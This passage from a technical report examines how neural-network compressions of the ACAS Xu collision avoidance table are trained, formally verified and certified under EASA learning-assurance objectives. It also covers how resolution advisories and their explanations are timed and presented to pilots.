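- *θ*, the bearing of the other aircraft;
- *ψ*, its heading relative to one's own;
- *v_own* and *v_int*, the speeds of the two aircraft;
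- *τ*, which here means the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation;
- the previous advisory.

The system chooses between a weak or strong left turn, a weak or strong right turn, and "clear of conflict", which requires no turn.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of the optimisation's raw output as hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning the horizontal table by a factor of about 180 still leaves more than 2 GB, and a unit would need about 4 GB of memory to use it. A current flight management computer has 512 MB, according to the paper. Airliners have less need of compression because regulators already accept ACAS Xa equipment with a stored table.

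A table also needs a rule for situations that fall between its entries. *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks*, documentation from the engineering software company MathWorks, warns that the wrong rule can result in collisions. A network needs no such rule because it produces an output for any input, but training, rather than a specification, determines its behaviour between the table's entries.

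### Training a network to rank advisories

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) trains networks to estimate the table's score for each advisory. The best-known version has 45 networks, one for each combination of nine values of *τ* and five previous advisories. Each network takes the other five variables as inputs and outputs five scores, one for each possible advisory. The system selects the advisory with the best score.

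Each network has six hidden layers with 300 nodes in total, according to *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018). Each node is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. With 50 nodes per layer, a network has about 13,300 weights, so all 45 networks have about 600,000. At four bytes per weight, these take up 2.4 MB, close to the roughly 3 MB reported in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020).

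Training adjusts the weights to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how far the network's estimates are from the table. The usual loss is the squared error, which suits this task poorly because it treats harmless and dangerous errors alike. In the invented example from the previous section, "Climb" had an expected cost of 0.032 and waiting had 0.062. Suppose that a network misjudges both by 0.02:

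| | Estimate for "Climb" | Estimate for waiting | Squared error | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0 | Climb |
| Network A | 0.012 | 0.082 | 0.0008 | Climb |
| Network B | 0.052 | 0.042 | 0.0008 | Wait |

Julian and colleagues therefore use an asymmetric loss. In simplified form, with *J* for the table's cost and *Ĵ* for the network's estimate, it is:

loss = Σ w · (J − Ĵ)², summed over all advisories

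The weight *w* is large if the error makes the best advisory look worse or another advisory look better, and 1 otherwise. With a weight of 10, network B would have ten times the loss of network A. The weighting makes wrong choices rarer but can't rule them out. Those that remain are likely to occur where two advisories have nearly equal costs.

### Proving a property of the network

Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argue in *Reluplex* that such tests cannot show that a network has no faults, because its inputs are continuous and a fault may lie between any two tested points. Their solver, also called Reluplex, was the first of its kind designed for deep neural networks, and it checks a stated property for every input in a region.

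One of their properties covers an aircraft that is close, directly ahead and flying towards one's own. In that situation, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". In symbols, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second:

if 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

then Ĵ(clear of conflict) > min Ĵ(a), taken over the four turn advisories *a*

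The lowest score wins, so the second line means that at least one turn must beat "clear of conflict".

Reluplex tries to prove the property by searching the region for an exception, which is an input that gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score. Once it fixes whether each node passes on its value or gives zero, the network reduces to a set of linear equations and inequalities that a standard method can solve. But 300 nodes allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, so Reluplex postpones each decision and splits the problem only when it has to. If every branch ends in a contradiction, the property holds for the whole region. Any exception it finds gives engineers a specific encounter to examine.

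In 2017, this property held for all 42 networks tested. Christensen and colleagues credit Reluplex with proving ten properties, but in the original results the solver found exceptions to two of them and ran out of time on some of the other checks.

The proved property is also narrow. At these speeds the aircraft close at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they are less than one second apart, and a turn begun then would make little difference. The proof usefully rules out an absurd output, but it does not establish that the network gave good advice 25 seconds earlier.

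### What verification tools can do now

Checking a single property of these networks, like the one above, has become much easier, and an applicant no longer needs a research team to do it. The 45 networks are a standard benchmark in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, and MathWorks uses them in a worked example for its commercial software. The example also shows how to check a network's stability across its input space.

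Many newer tools calculate a set guaranteed to contain every output the network could give for a region of inputs. If the whole set is acceptable, the property holds. If part of it is not, the network may violate the property, or the calculation may have been too coarse. Christensen and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison of such methods for collision avoidance, which found no tool that always reaches an answer and can also handle large problems.

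Checking that the network agrees with the entire table is a much larger task than checking any single property, and so is checking that it is safe over a whole encounter. During an encounter, the network's advisory changes the aircraft's path, which changes the network's next input. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* points out that engineers lacked a proof that no collision can happen from any starting position. Proofs over whole encounters do exist for two simplified, open-source systems: HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises climbs and descents. Most of the recent research uses these two systems.

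### Learning assurance and the operational design domain

Engineers cannot trace a network's weights to its requirements as they can with ordinary code, so EASA adds *learning assurance*. It defines this as all the planned and systematic actions used to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The component should then meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, generalise sufficiently to new data and be sufficiently robust.

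EASA arranges the work in a W-shaped process. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design on the way down and testing on the way up. The W adds steps in the middle for preparing the data, training the model and verifying it. Engineers then put the model into the airborne software or hardware and verify it again.

All of these steps depend on knowing the conditions in which the network has to work. EASA asks for an *operational domain* (OD) at system level, which covers conditions such as geography and weather and records where the range of one depends on another. The *operational design domain* (ODD) refines this for the learned component in enough detail to guide data collection and the monitoring of inputs in flight. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*,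 caution that the car industry uses "ODD" for the system-level description, so an applicant who borrows a car-industry method may define the system's domain instead of the learned component's.

EASA's research project on machine learning approval, MLEAP, defined an OD and ODD for ACAS Xu. According to Christensen and colleagues, it based them on the network's own inputs, such as distance and speed. Engineers can then take the ranges directly from the ACAS X standards. Werner and colleagues instead derive the ODD from a wider classification of the surroundings. They report that their ODD is more detailed than others for the same use.

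Christensen and colleagues treat the narrow and wide versions as equivalent for their purposes, although some wide versions include the pilot's reaction time. That equivalence seems doubtful for a certification project. Reaction time isn't an input to the network, but the table's costs assume a particular pilot response, so a network can match the table perfectly and still give poor advice to a slower pilot. The applicant should at least keep reaction time in the OD.

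Two studies from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), both from August 2026, show how much depends on this definition. The Safety Nets study trains networks for HCAS and VCAS. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, assess simulation data for the same two systems. Their ranges differ from each other and from those in the standards:

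| Condition | ACAS X standards | Safety Nets study | Coverage study |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS: distance | Up to about 85,000 ft | 0–56,000 ft | 0–56,000 ft |
| HCAS: own speed | 0–1,013 ft/s | 200 ft/s | 865 ft/s |
| HCAS: other aircraft's speed | 0–1,013 ft/s | 200 ft/s | 845–868 ft/s |
| VCAS: relative altitude | ±10,000 ft | ±8,000 ft | ±2,800 ft |
| VCAS: own vertical speed | ±10,000 ft/min | ±6,000 ft/min | ±3,200 ft/min |
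| VCAS: other aircraft's vertical speed | ±10,000 ft/min | ±6,000 ft/min | 0 |

The speeds in the two HCAS studies do not overlap, so the simulation data from one could not support approval of the networks from the other. Both teams present their work only as a demonstration of method, but the mismatch shows why an applicant should settle the ODD before any training or testing.

A list of ranges has another weakness, which is that it admits combinations that never occur, such as a very high speed at a very low altitude. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the ODD from recorded conditions instead. They place a bell-shaped function around each recorded point and combine the functions into a single score:

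α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(x)), multiplied over all recorded points *i*

A new condition *x* counts as inside the ODD if its score α(x) reaches a set threshold. The method follows the shape of the data and always gives the same answer for the same input, which helps with certification. Its weakness for collision avoidance is its reliance on recorded data. The most important encounters are rare, and the method will tend to place an unrecorded one outside the ODD even if the system has to handle it.

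### Testing whether the data match the domain

EASA wants the data to be complete and representative. Data are complete if they span the ODD and the combinations within it, and representative if they follow the distribution that the ODD prescribes. Stefani and colleagues address representativeness one parameter at a time.

They used 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations of HCAS and VCAS, in which random encounters began about 55 seconds before the closest point of approach. The simulated aircraft responded to advisories automatically at about 30 seconds. The researchers used expert judgement to choose a target distribution for each parameter. For example, they expected the time to closest approach to be uniformly distributed and an aircraft's own vertical speed to be normally distributed.

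They first tried the chi-squared test, one of the methods that EASA suggests. It divides a parameter's range into bins and compares the number of observations in each with the expected number. With so many rows it rejected even the time to closest approach, which matched its target almost perfectly. In a large enough sample, the test treats any trivial difference as significant. The researchers replaced it with two measures of how large the difference is:

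D = Σ P · log(P / Q)

V = √(χ² / n)

*P* is the target share of each bin, *Q* is the observed share, χ² is the chi-squared statistic and *n* is the number of observations. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which rises sharply when the data lack conditions that the target includes. *V* is Cramér's V, which measures the overall difference. Stefani and colleagues first require data in every bin, then a rating of at least "good" on both measures, meaning *D* below 0.15 and *V* below 0.20. They set these thresholds themselves because EASA sets none.

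| Parameter | Bins with data | D | V as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS: relative altitude | 89.65% | 1.0382 | 0.1682 |
| VCAS: own vertical speed | 64.35% | 1.5507 | 0.2357 |
| VCAS: time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.0013 |
| HCAS: distance | 100% | 0.0236 | 0.0212 |
| HCAS: bearing | 99.41% | 1.1164 | 0.2782 |
| HCAS: relative heading | 95.29% | 1.1599 | 0.5563 |
| HCAS: other aircraft's speed | 100% | 0.0444 | 0.0202 |
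| HCAS: time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0019 | 0.0060 |

Four of the eight parameters pass. Relative altitude fails because most of the data lie within 500 feet of zero, while the target distribution spreads across 2,800 feet either way. The target may be wrong, since dangerous encounters concentrate at small altitude differences, as Stefani and colleagues acknowledge. A certifier therefore has to judge whether the target distribution is appropriate before relying on the score.

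The published values of *V* also need checking, because they do not fit the published formula. With at most 1.97 million rows, a *V* of 0.0013 implies a chi-squared statistic of about 3. With 100 bins, a statistic that small would easily pass the test, but the researchers report a decisive rejection. Most of the values would fit if the calculation had also divided by the square root of one less than the number of bins, which is about 10 for 100 bins. Correcting for this would lower the rating for HCAS distance from "excellent" to "moderate", so it would no longer pass, and the four failing parameters would fail on both measures. An applicant who adopts the method should recalculate the values before relying on the thresholds.

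Even with a perfect result, the data might cover each parameter separately but not their combinations. For example, it could include the right shares of high closing speeds and small altitude differences but too few encounters with both.

### Keeping the table as a fallback

A *hybrid design* uses the network where engineers have shown that it agrees with the table and uses the table everywhere else. Damour and colleagues proposed this for ACAS Xu in 2021. They divided the possible situations into boxes whose edges follow the table's grid, then used verification tools to check, for each box, whether the network could give an advisory inconsistent with the table. Boxes that failed the check, or that the tools couldn't resolve, went into the *safety net*, the part of the table kept on board. In flight, a small program looks up the current box and selects either the network or the safety net.

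The trial covered 304,000 boxes, at *τ* = 0 and with fixed speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second. In Christensen and colleagues' summary, the two best configurations agreed with the table in 95.4 and 95.8 per cent of cases. Their safety nets took up 162 and 39 kB, and their networks took up 122 and 218 MB. The 122 MB figure is worth checking in the original source before relying on it, because it is hard to reconcile with the stated width of 50 nodes per layer. At that width, 45 networks with six layers each need about 2.4 MB.

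*Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022) turns the design into an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence. In this argument, the table is the specification, so the network's agreement with the table counts as verification. Gabreau and colleagues based the argument on an early draft of ED-324/ARP6983 and describe it as their own free interpretation, so it is a useful model but not a recognised means of compliance.

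A later ACAS Xu study by Gabreau and colleagues deals with *exact implementation* under the same draft standard, which means that the airborne network must reproduce the behaviour of the trained one. Engineers train and verify a network on a workstation, then convert it for the aircraft's processor, where different rounding can change the scores slightly. Near a boundary between advisories, this small change could turn "weak left" into "clear of conflict". Exact implementation matters especially for a hybrid design, because the safety net contains only the errors found on the workstation and would not catch a new one in the airborne version.

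Christensen and colleagues compared each network with the table at every grid point, rather than checking boxes, and stored the correct advisory wherever the two differed. HCAS uses 40 networks with 53,792 points each, and VCAS uses nine with about 4.05 million points each. After trying different sizes and designs, they chose three hidden layers for HCAS and five for VCAS, with 100 nodes per layer. Training took 77 hours for HCAS and 269 hours for VCAS. The hybrid of networks and stored advisories needs less than a tenth of a millisecond per advisory on a workstation, and the update interval is one second.

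| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Points where the network is correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the safety net | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain list of advisories, one byte per point (calculated here) | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

In the trials, the typical VCAS network made far fewer errors than the typical HCAS network, but the final VCAS average is worse. A few of the nine networks probably performed badly, so a certifier should ask for each network's results as well as the average.

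Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4 GB needed for ACAS Xu, but HCAS and VCAS are much smaller systems. Their hybrids store only the winning advisory for each point and discard the costs. A plain list of those advisories would take less memory than either hybrid (last row of the table) and give the same answers at every grid point. It would also contain no machine learning, so the AI objectives would not apply. Christensen and colleagues say more efficient storage could reduce the VCAS hybrid to about 20 MiB, but a list can also be packed more tightly.

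The case for a network is stronger at full scale. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the complete ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points for each network, over 20,000 times as many as HCAS. A plain list would need more than 1 GB for each combination of *τ* and previous advisory. But they expect a full-scale hybrid to be considerably larger too, and nobody has yet shown that one would fit. An applicant should therefore compare any proposed network with the simplest table that gives the same advisories.

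The hybrid is attractive for certification mainly because it replaces statistical evidence with a complete check. EASA's objective LM-04 requires limits on how much worse a model may perform on new data, and for large networks these limits are usually too loose to be useful. Christensen and colleagues argue that this drop in performance is zero for the hybrid because the check covers every point in the grid. They claim the same benefit for LM-10 and IMP-11, which require verification of the trained model and of the version that runs on the aircraft. For the reason given above, the IMP-11 claim holds only if engineers repeat the check on the airborne version. Proposed Issue 3 splits LM-04 into a limit set in advance and a check afterwards, and the hybrid's complete check would satisfy only the second. EASA's initial ban on learned components at assurance levels A and B would still apply.

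### Whether proof makes explanation unnecessary

A developer might argue that a certifier who has a proof doesn't need an explanation. The argument has some merit, because a proof covers every input in its region and an explanation can be persuasive but wrong.

Engineers have to choose which properties to verify, and a proof that the network satisfies them cannot show that the list is complete. A network could satisfy all ten properties in *Reluplex* and still alert far too often on parallel approaches, because none of the properties concerns them. Engineers discover which properties matter by studying surprising advisories and asking what caused them, so they need explanations to write the list.

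A proof can also be hard to interpret. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* describes 177 input regions in which Reluplex proved an ACAS Xu network safe. In 125 of them the proof rules out every wrong advisory, and in the other 52 it rules out particular ones. In one region, the network always gives "clear of conflict" for any input within 0.28 of the point (0.19, 0.31, 0.28, 0.33, 0.33). These numbers are rescaled values of the five inputs, so a certifier cannot tell which encounters the proof covers until somebody converts them into distances, angles and speeds. The conversion still would not explain why "clear of conflict" is the right advice there.

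Checking the single property that the network always gives the table's advisory is better than checking a longer list of properties that might be incomplete. If this property holds, engineers can explain each advisory from the table's costs, as they would for ACAS X itself. The network is then just a compressed way to store the table's advisories, so its inner workings need no separate explanation.

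This reply is sound only where the agreement holds, and in the published designs the agreement is incomplete. The Safety Nets guarantee applies only at grid points. In flight, the system rounds each situation to the nearest grid point, whereas the original table interpolates between points. HCAS has grid points every 9 degrees of bearing, so the system can misplace the other aircraft by up to 4.5 degrees, or about 3,100 feet sideways at a distance of 40,000 feet. The advisory will match the table's advisory for the rounded position, but not necessarily for the real one. Damour's boxes cover the space between points, so they support the argument better, but they were tried on a much smaller problem.

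Checking that a network matches the table's advisories is also a weaker test than checking that it matches the costs. ACAS X averages the costs over the possible states, and a network that stores only the best advisory for each state has no costs to average. It can therefore match the table at every grid point and still give a different advisory when the state is uncertain. In the invented example, suppose the other aircraft is 60 per cent likely to be climbing and 40 per cent likely to be level. The average costs are 0.052 for "Climb" and 0.069 for "Descend", so the full table would advise a climb. "Descend" is the best advisory if the other aircraft is climbing, so a system that looks up only the most likely state would advise a descent.

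The same loss affects coordination, where ACAS X needs its next-best advisory if the other aircraft has ruled out the best one. A network trained only to pick the best advisory also scores the others, but those scores are not costs, and its second choice may not match the table's. The networks of Julian and colleagues estimate the costs, so they can keep this part of the logic if engineers check the size of the errors as well as the final choice.

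Finally, a network that matched the table everywhere would also reproduce its faults. *Using Deep RL to Improve the ACAS-Xu Policy* (Perotto, 2024) criticises the ACAS Xu table for forcing continuous observations into artificial steps and for covering only one other aircraft when there may be several. The network's agreement score would not reveal these limits, but an explanation of the table can, because it includes the assumptions behind the costs.

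An applicant can still use the table to explain a network if the network reproduces the costs closely enough to preserve the ranking of advisories, and if engineers check this between grid points too and repeat the check on the airborne version. They should also keep the full table on the ground, where they can compare its costs with any advisory the network gave. If the two disagree, the table can explain what the advisory should have been, but engineers have to look for the cause of the error in the network and its training data. EASA's objectives allow for this by listing explainability (EXP-01 to EXP-03) separately from verification (LM-10 and IMP-11), so an applicant who has met the verification objectives still has to address explainability.

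## Deciding what the pilot is told, and when

An instruction such as "Climb, climb" needs to be hard for the pilot to misunderstand, while the reasons for it can be explained in training or after the encounter. EASA's guidance mostly supports this division, but one of its objectives conflicts with the pilot's duty to comply, and its statements on timing are slightly inconsistent.

Objectives EXP-10 to EXP-17 in Issue 2 deal with explanations for end users. They formally apply only to systems with a learned component, but pilots hear much the same advisories whichever system computes them. Experience with TCAS II and ACAS Xa is therefore a good guide to what the objectives would mean in practice.

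### Which outputs need an explanation

Under EXP-10, the applicant should characterise the need for an explanation of each output that bears on the user's tasks. A collision avoidance system has several such outputs, and the needs differ:

| Output | What the crew needs to understand | When |
|---|---|---|
| TA | Where the traffic is, and that an RA may follow | At once |
| First RA ("Climb, climb") | Which way to fly, and how fast | At once; reasons in training or afterwards |
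| Changed RA ("Increase climb", "Descend, descend NOW") | That the earlier instruction no longer applies | At once |
| Weakened RA ("Level off") | That the vertical distance is now sufficient but the encounter is not over | At once |
| "Clear of conflict" | That the crew can return to its clearance | At once |
| RA removed without "Clear of conflict" | That the danger may remain | As soon as no more urgent warning is active |

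The largest gap in present systems is in the last row. Besides the urgent warnings and low altitude mentioned earlier, EUROCONTROL lists two causes of a silent removal: the system lost track of the other aircraft, or the other crew switched off its RAs. Whatever the cause, the crew sees only that the guidance disappears. A few words of text would help more here than during the climb, because the crew no longer has an RA to fly and reading would not delay a response. If a ground-proximity warning caused the removal, the text would have to wait until that warning ended.

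An applicant answering EXP-10 can argue that an RA needs no explanation at a particular moment, but not that RAs never need one. EASA expects explanations to help users make decisions at AI level 1B and cooperate with the system at level 2A.

### What the crew already sees and hears

EXP-11 requires explanations in a clear and unambiguous form. Under EASA's anticipated means of compliance, the user should perceive the explanation correctly, understand it in the context of the task and be able to act on it.

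For a climb advisory, the crew hears "Climb, climb" and sees the other aircraft's symbol turn into a red square on the traffic display. Next to the square is the aircraft's relative altitude in hundreds of feet, with an arrow if it is climbing or descending at more than 500 feet per minute. Modern flight displays show how to fly the manoeuvre in two main ways. Some mark vertical speeds in green and red, as described earlier, while others place a red shape over the pitch angles to avoid and have no green area. Either can be clear to a pilot who knows it, but a pilot who changes aircraft type has to learn that the red shape is an instruction even without a green area.

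Some spoken alerts also contain a little explanation. If the aircraft has to climb through the other aircraft's altitude, the crew hears "Climb, crossing climb". EUROCONTROL notes that such advisories can give pilots the impression that the system is sending them towards the traffic. The crew can tell from the word "crossing" that this is intended, and because the word comes after the instruction, they can already be moving the controls when they hear it. However, an advisory can involve a crossing even when the announcement doesn't include the word.

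### "Adjust vertical speed"

Some pilots flew the wrong way in response to the unclear "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" advisory in TCAS II version 7.0. The phrase was used for reductions to 0, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 feet per minute, but it did not specify the direction of the change or the target, so the pilot had to find both on the display.

The 15 opposite responses mentioned earlier come from SIRE+, a EUROCONTROL project on TCAS II. Other pilots reduced their vertical speed as instructed but flew through their cleared level, which often set off another RA on an aircraft above or below. The FAA also reports altitude deviations and losses of separation after crews misread the phrase.

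The designers changed the instruction to "Level off, level off" rather than adding a reason, as in "Adjust vertical speed, traffic above". The new wording states the result the pilot should achieve, and pilots level off on every flight.

The 15 cases show that trained crews could reverse the meaning of an official phrase under pressure. They do not provide a rate, because EUROCONTROL does not state how many of these advisories crews received, and it gives no matching count for "Level off". The change to "Level off" also replaced four targets with one, so the case does not isolate the effect of wording. A reason such as "traffic above" might have helped some of the pilots, since it implies a slower climb, but they would still have had to work out the manoeuvre. "Level off" removes that step. An applicant with limited time for human factors work should therefore test the instruction before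 designing reasons to go with it.

The old phrase has not disappeared, as the FAA's 2024 circular still permitted version 7.0 in US airspace. Version 7.1 has a similar weakness. Suppose an aircraft is descending at more than 2,500 feet per minute, the crew is slow to respond to "Climb", and the system reverses the advisory. TCAS II then announces "Maintain vertical speed, maintain", without the "NOW" that marks other reversals. If the pilot has just begun to pull up, the vertical speed may already be in the red range. ACAS Xa announces "Descend, descend NOW" in the same situation.

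A simple test for EXP-11 is to play each phrase to pilots without the display and ask what they would do. "Climb, climb" should pass easily. "Monitor vertical speed" would fail, because the same phrase is used to forbid a climb in some encounters and a descent in others. This ambiguity is tolerable only because the crew does not have to change the flight path.

### Assessing an advisory or obeying it

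EXP-12 is the hardest objective to apply to an RA. The applicant should define explanations so that the person who receives them can assess whether the system's decision or action is appropriate. EASA suggests six kinds of content, which fit a climb advisory as follows:

| Content | What the crew has now | Best place to give it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal of the action | A red alert, which implies a threat of collision | Pilot training |
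| Assumptions and context used to train the model | Nothing on the display | Pilot training |
| Usual way of reasoning, with the weight of each factor | Nothing on the display | Pilot training, in outline |
| Circumstances the system analysed | The other aircraft's approximate position, relative altitude and vertical trend | Traffic display |
| Trade-offs between different aims | Nothing on the display | Pilot training |
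| Sources of data | With one ACAS Xa option, a distinct symbol for traffic that can cause a TA but never an RA | Traffic display |

ACAS X represents the weight of each factor as a set of costs, which a designer could display. In *ACAS X*, Rosenkrans (2014) reports an example in which not alerting had a cost of 0.8 and levelling off a cost of 0.1, so the system selected "Level off". The pilot would hear only that instruction. Displaying the costs could mislead a pilot when they are close together. In the simulated encounter described earlier, "Descend" had a cost of 0.012 and no advisory 0.013, and a pilot who saw those figures might well have stayed level. The costs include a penalty for alerting, so a small difference between them does not mean that the danger is small.

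EUROCONTROL states that a pilot "cannot (and should not)" assess in real time whether a resolution advisory (RA) is operationally required. EXP-12 therefore seems to call for an assessment that operating procedures rule out, and a better explanation would not remove this objection.

One good argument for explaining an RA to the crew concerns trust. According to Rosenkrans, more than 80 per cent of TCAS II alerts came when the two aircraft were safely separated, as intended. Most RAs occur in the last 2,000 feet before an aircraft levels off, and many pilots regard them as unnecessary. EASA warns that bad experience with a system can lead users to turn it off. With TCAS II, the nearest equivalent is to select TA-only mode, which deprives the crew of RAs and makes other aircraft's systems treat the aircraft as if it had no collision avoidance system.

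Another reason to explain advisories is that they can surprise pilots, particularly crossing advisories. A pilot might also want to know the source of an alert in case the surveillance is faulty. Finally, the pilot may have information about the terrain that the system lacks. The system stops issuing "Descend" advisories below about 1,100 feet above ground, but it relies on a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly below the aircraft and cannot detect a ridge ahead.

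Displaying a reason during the RA would do little about most of these problems. Distrust builds up over many alerts, so training and later review can address it. The word "crossing" already deals with one common surprise. If the system is tracking an aircraft that does not exist, an explanation generated from the same track will describe that aircraft convincingly. A pilot near high ground needs information about the ground, which comes from a separate terrain warning that takes priority over the RA.

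The arguments against explaining an RA while the crew is flying it are stronger. Reading takes time, and a pilot given a reason may start to judge it using poorer information than the system has. The traffic display gives altitude in steps of 100 feet, while the system can work in steps of 25. An aircraft climbing at just under 500 feet per minute has no arrow on the display, but it climbs about 200 feet in 25 seconds. According to EUROCONTROL, the bearing error is usually no more than 5 degrees but can exceed 30. The crew also doesn't know what the other pilot intends or what a controller has told that pilot, and may be looking at the wrong aircraft.

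A mistaken judgement also affects the other aircraft. If one crew ignores a coordinated RA, the other aircraft's system still has to avoid advisories that conflict with that RA. EUROCONTROL warns that the second crew may then be less well protected than if the first aircraft had carried no system.

The wording of EXP-12 leaves some room to resolve the conflict. The user should be able to assess the decision or action "as expected", and an applicant can argue that the expected assessment is whatever operating procedures assign to the pilot. For an RA, that is a short list. An applicant could write:

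*During an RA, the crew uses the display to check that the aircraft is flying the required vertical speed, and remains alert to higher-priority warnings and the other published exceptions. The crew does not assess whether the RA was necessary. Training and the explanation available after the event support that assessment.*

This reading is narrower than the plain sense of the objective, and Issue 2 does not confirm that EASA would accept it. The applicant should get EASA's agreement before designing the display. The alternative would be to let the pilot verify the RA, but there is no time for that.

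### How much detail, and who sets it

Under EXP-13, the applicant should define how detailed the explanations are, based on the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the user's general trust in the system. These factors conflict in an RA. EASA expects users with little trust to want more detail, and users in time-critical situations to need concise explanations. A sceptical pilot 25 seconds from the closest approach is in both groups. The situation should take priority and the explanation should be concise, because the pilot has little time during the RA and can get the detail before the flight.

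More detail becomes less useful even when users have plenty of time. In its account of TAPAS, a project on explainable AI for air traffic control, the European Commission quotes a participant who said that exhaustive explanations stop adding value once they become too complex, and that users then have to trust the underlying logic. A pilot flying an RA will reach that point much sooner than a controller planning traffic.

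A suitable level of detail for "Climb, climb" is the direction and vertical speed to fly, with the traffic's relative altitude available at a glance. For a traffic advisory (TA), it is the traffic's position, relative altitude and trend. In either case, the pilot doesn't need a cost, a probability or a list of rejected manoeuvres.

EXP-14 applies only if the design lets users customise explanations. EASA describes three ways to set the level of detail:

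- *The designer sets a default.* This is the right choice for the RA itself. Two pilots share the alert and have to practise a single response to it, so its wording should not depend on anyone's preferences.
- *The user chooses in advance.* Many traffic displays already work this way. Pilots can select the range and the band of altitudes, and on some aircraft they can choose between relative altitude and flight level.
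- *The system adapts to the situation within limits set by the designer.* Current displays do this in a small way, since they show the aircraft that caused an alert even if it lies outside the selected band of altitudes. A designer could go further by removing optional detail when an RA begins and restoring it after "Clear of conflict".

Airlines also make choices that affect what a pilot sees, such as whether to install an optional function. EASA suggests that users could be told about this kind of customisation before operation. This information belongs in training and in the aircraft's manuals, because a pilot who first sees a symbol during an encounter has to interpret it with little time to do so.

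### What five seconds of reading costs

EXP-15 requires the applicant to define when the explanation will be available, taking into account how urgent the situation is, what the user needs and how the explanation affects the operation. For an RA, the effect on the operation is easy to calculate. Suppose that the other aircraft stays level and the advisory does not change. The height gained by the closest point of approach is then:

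height = v · (T − r − v / 2a)

Here *v* is the climb rate of 25 feet per second (1,500 feet per minute), *T* is the warning time, *r* is the time before the pilot moves the controls, and *a* is the acceleration of 0.25 g, or about 8 feet per second squared. The last term, about 1.6 seconds, accounts for the time the aircraft takes to reach its full climb rate.

With 25 seconds of warning and the standard five-second response, this gives the 460 feet estimated earlier. If the pilot spends five more seconds reading before pulling up, the aircraft gains about 335 feet. Each second of reading therefore costs 25 feet, and five seconds cost 125 feet. The same calculation for the other TCAS II thresholds gives:

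| Warning time | Height gained, 5-second response | With 2 seconds of reading | With 5 seconds of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 210 ft | 160 ft | 85 ft |
| 20 seconds | 335 ft | 285 ft | 210 ft |
| 25 seconds | 460 ft | 410 ft | 335 ft |
| 30 seconds | 585 ft | 535 ft | 460 ft |
| 35 seconds | 710 ft | 660 ft | 585 ft |

The loss is 125 feet in every row, but it matters far more near the ground. It removes about 60 per cent of the climb at 15 seconds and only 18 per cent at 35. Even at high altitude, where the proportion lost is smaller, there are reasons to avoid a short explanation. An RA can come later than the nominal threshold, for example after a sudden manoeuvre by the other aircraft, and pilots respond faster if they have practised one reaction for all altitudes.

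The system could still make up for the delay by strengthening the advisory to "Increase climb", which calls for 2,500 feet per minute and a more violent manoeuvre. If the pilot responds as expected, after 2.5 seconds and at 0.35 g, the aircraft would need nearly 11 seconds from the new advisory to recover 125 feet. With 25 seconds of warning, a pilot who has spent five seconds reading reaches the first climb rate only about 12 seconds before the closest approach. The system would therefore have about a second to detect the shortfall and strengthen the advisory.

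An explanation that appears after the pilot has begun to pull up does not reduce the height gained in this calculation, but it still competes for attention while the pilot holds the vertical speed in the green range and listens for changes. In a two-pilot crew, the pilot who is not flying could read it, but that pilot also has to monitor the manoeuvre and may have to report the RA to the controller. A spoken ten-word reason takes four seconds at about two and a half words per second, and the system will have re-evaluated the advisory about four times in that period. The reason could be out of date before the announcement ends, and the announcement would have to stop at once for an "Increase climb".

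EASA accepts this conclusion in its anticipated means of compliance for EXP-15 and EXP-16, which states that there will be "no need or benefit" for the user in getting a real-time explanation in a time-critical situation. However, under EXP-13, EASA expects users in time-critical situations to need concise explanations so that they can follow what the system does. In a note on timing, it also advises that the more information concerns short-term tactics, the more it should come before the action, and an RA is a very short-term, tactical action.

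The passages are compatible if each applies to a different part of the encounter. The TA warns the crew to prepare, normally 10 to 15 seconds before the RA. The RA, "Climb, climb" with its red and green markings, then gives the crew the concise information they need to follow the decision, and the reasons come later. This is an interpretation, and an applicant should set it out in the compliance documents, because an assessor who reads only the note on short-term tactics could expect a fuller explanation before the RA.

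### Explanations before, during and after

EASA calls the knowledge that users gain in training *latent explainability*. During operation, they use this knowledge to work out for themselves why the system behaves as it does. For collision avoidance, only this kind of explanation can be detailed without taking up time during the encounter.

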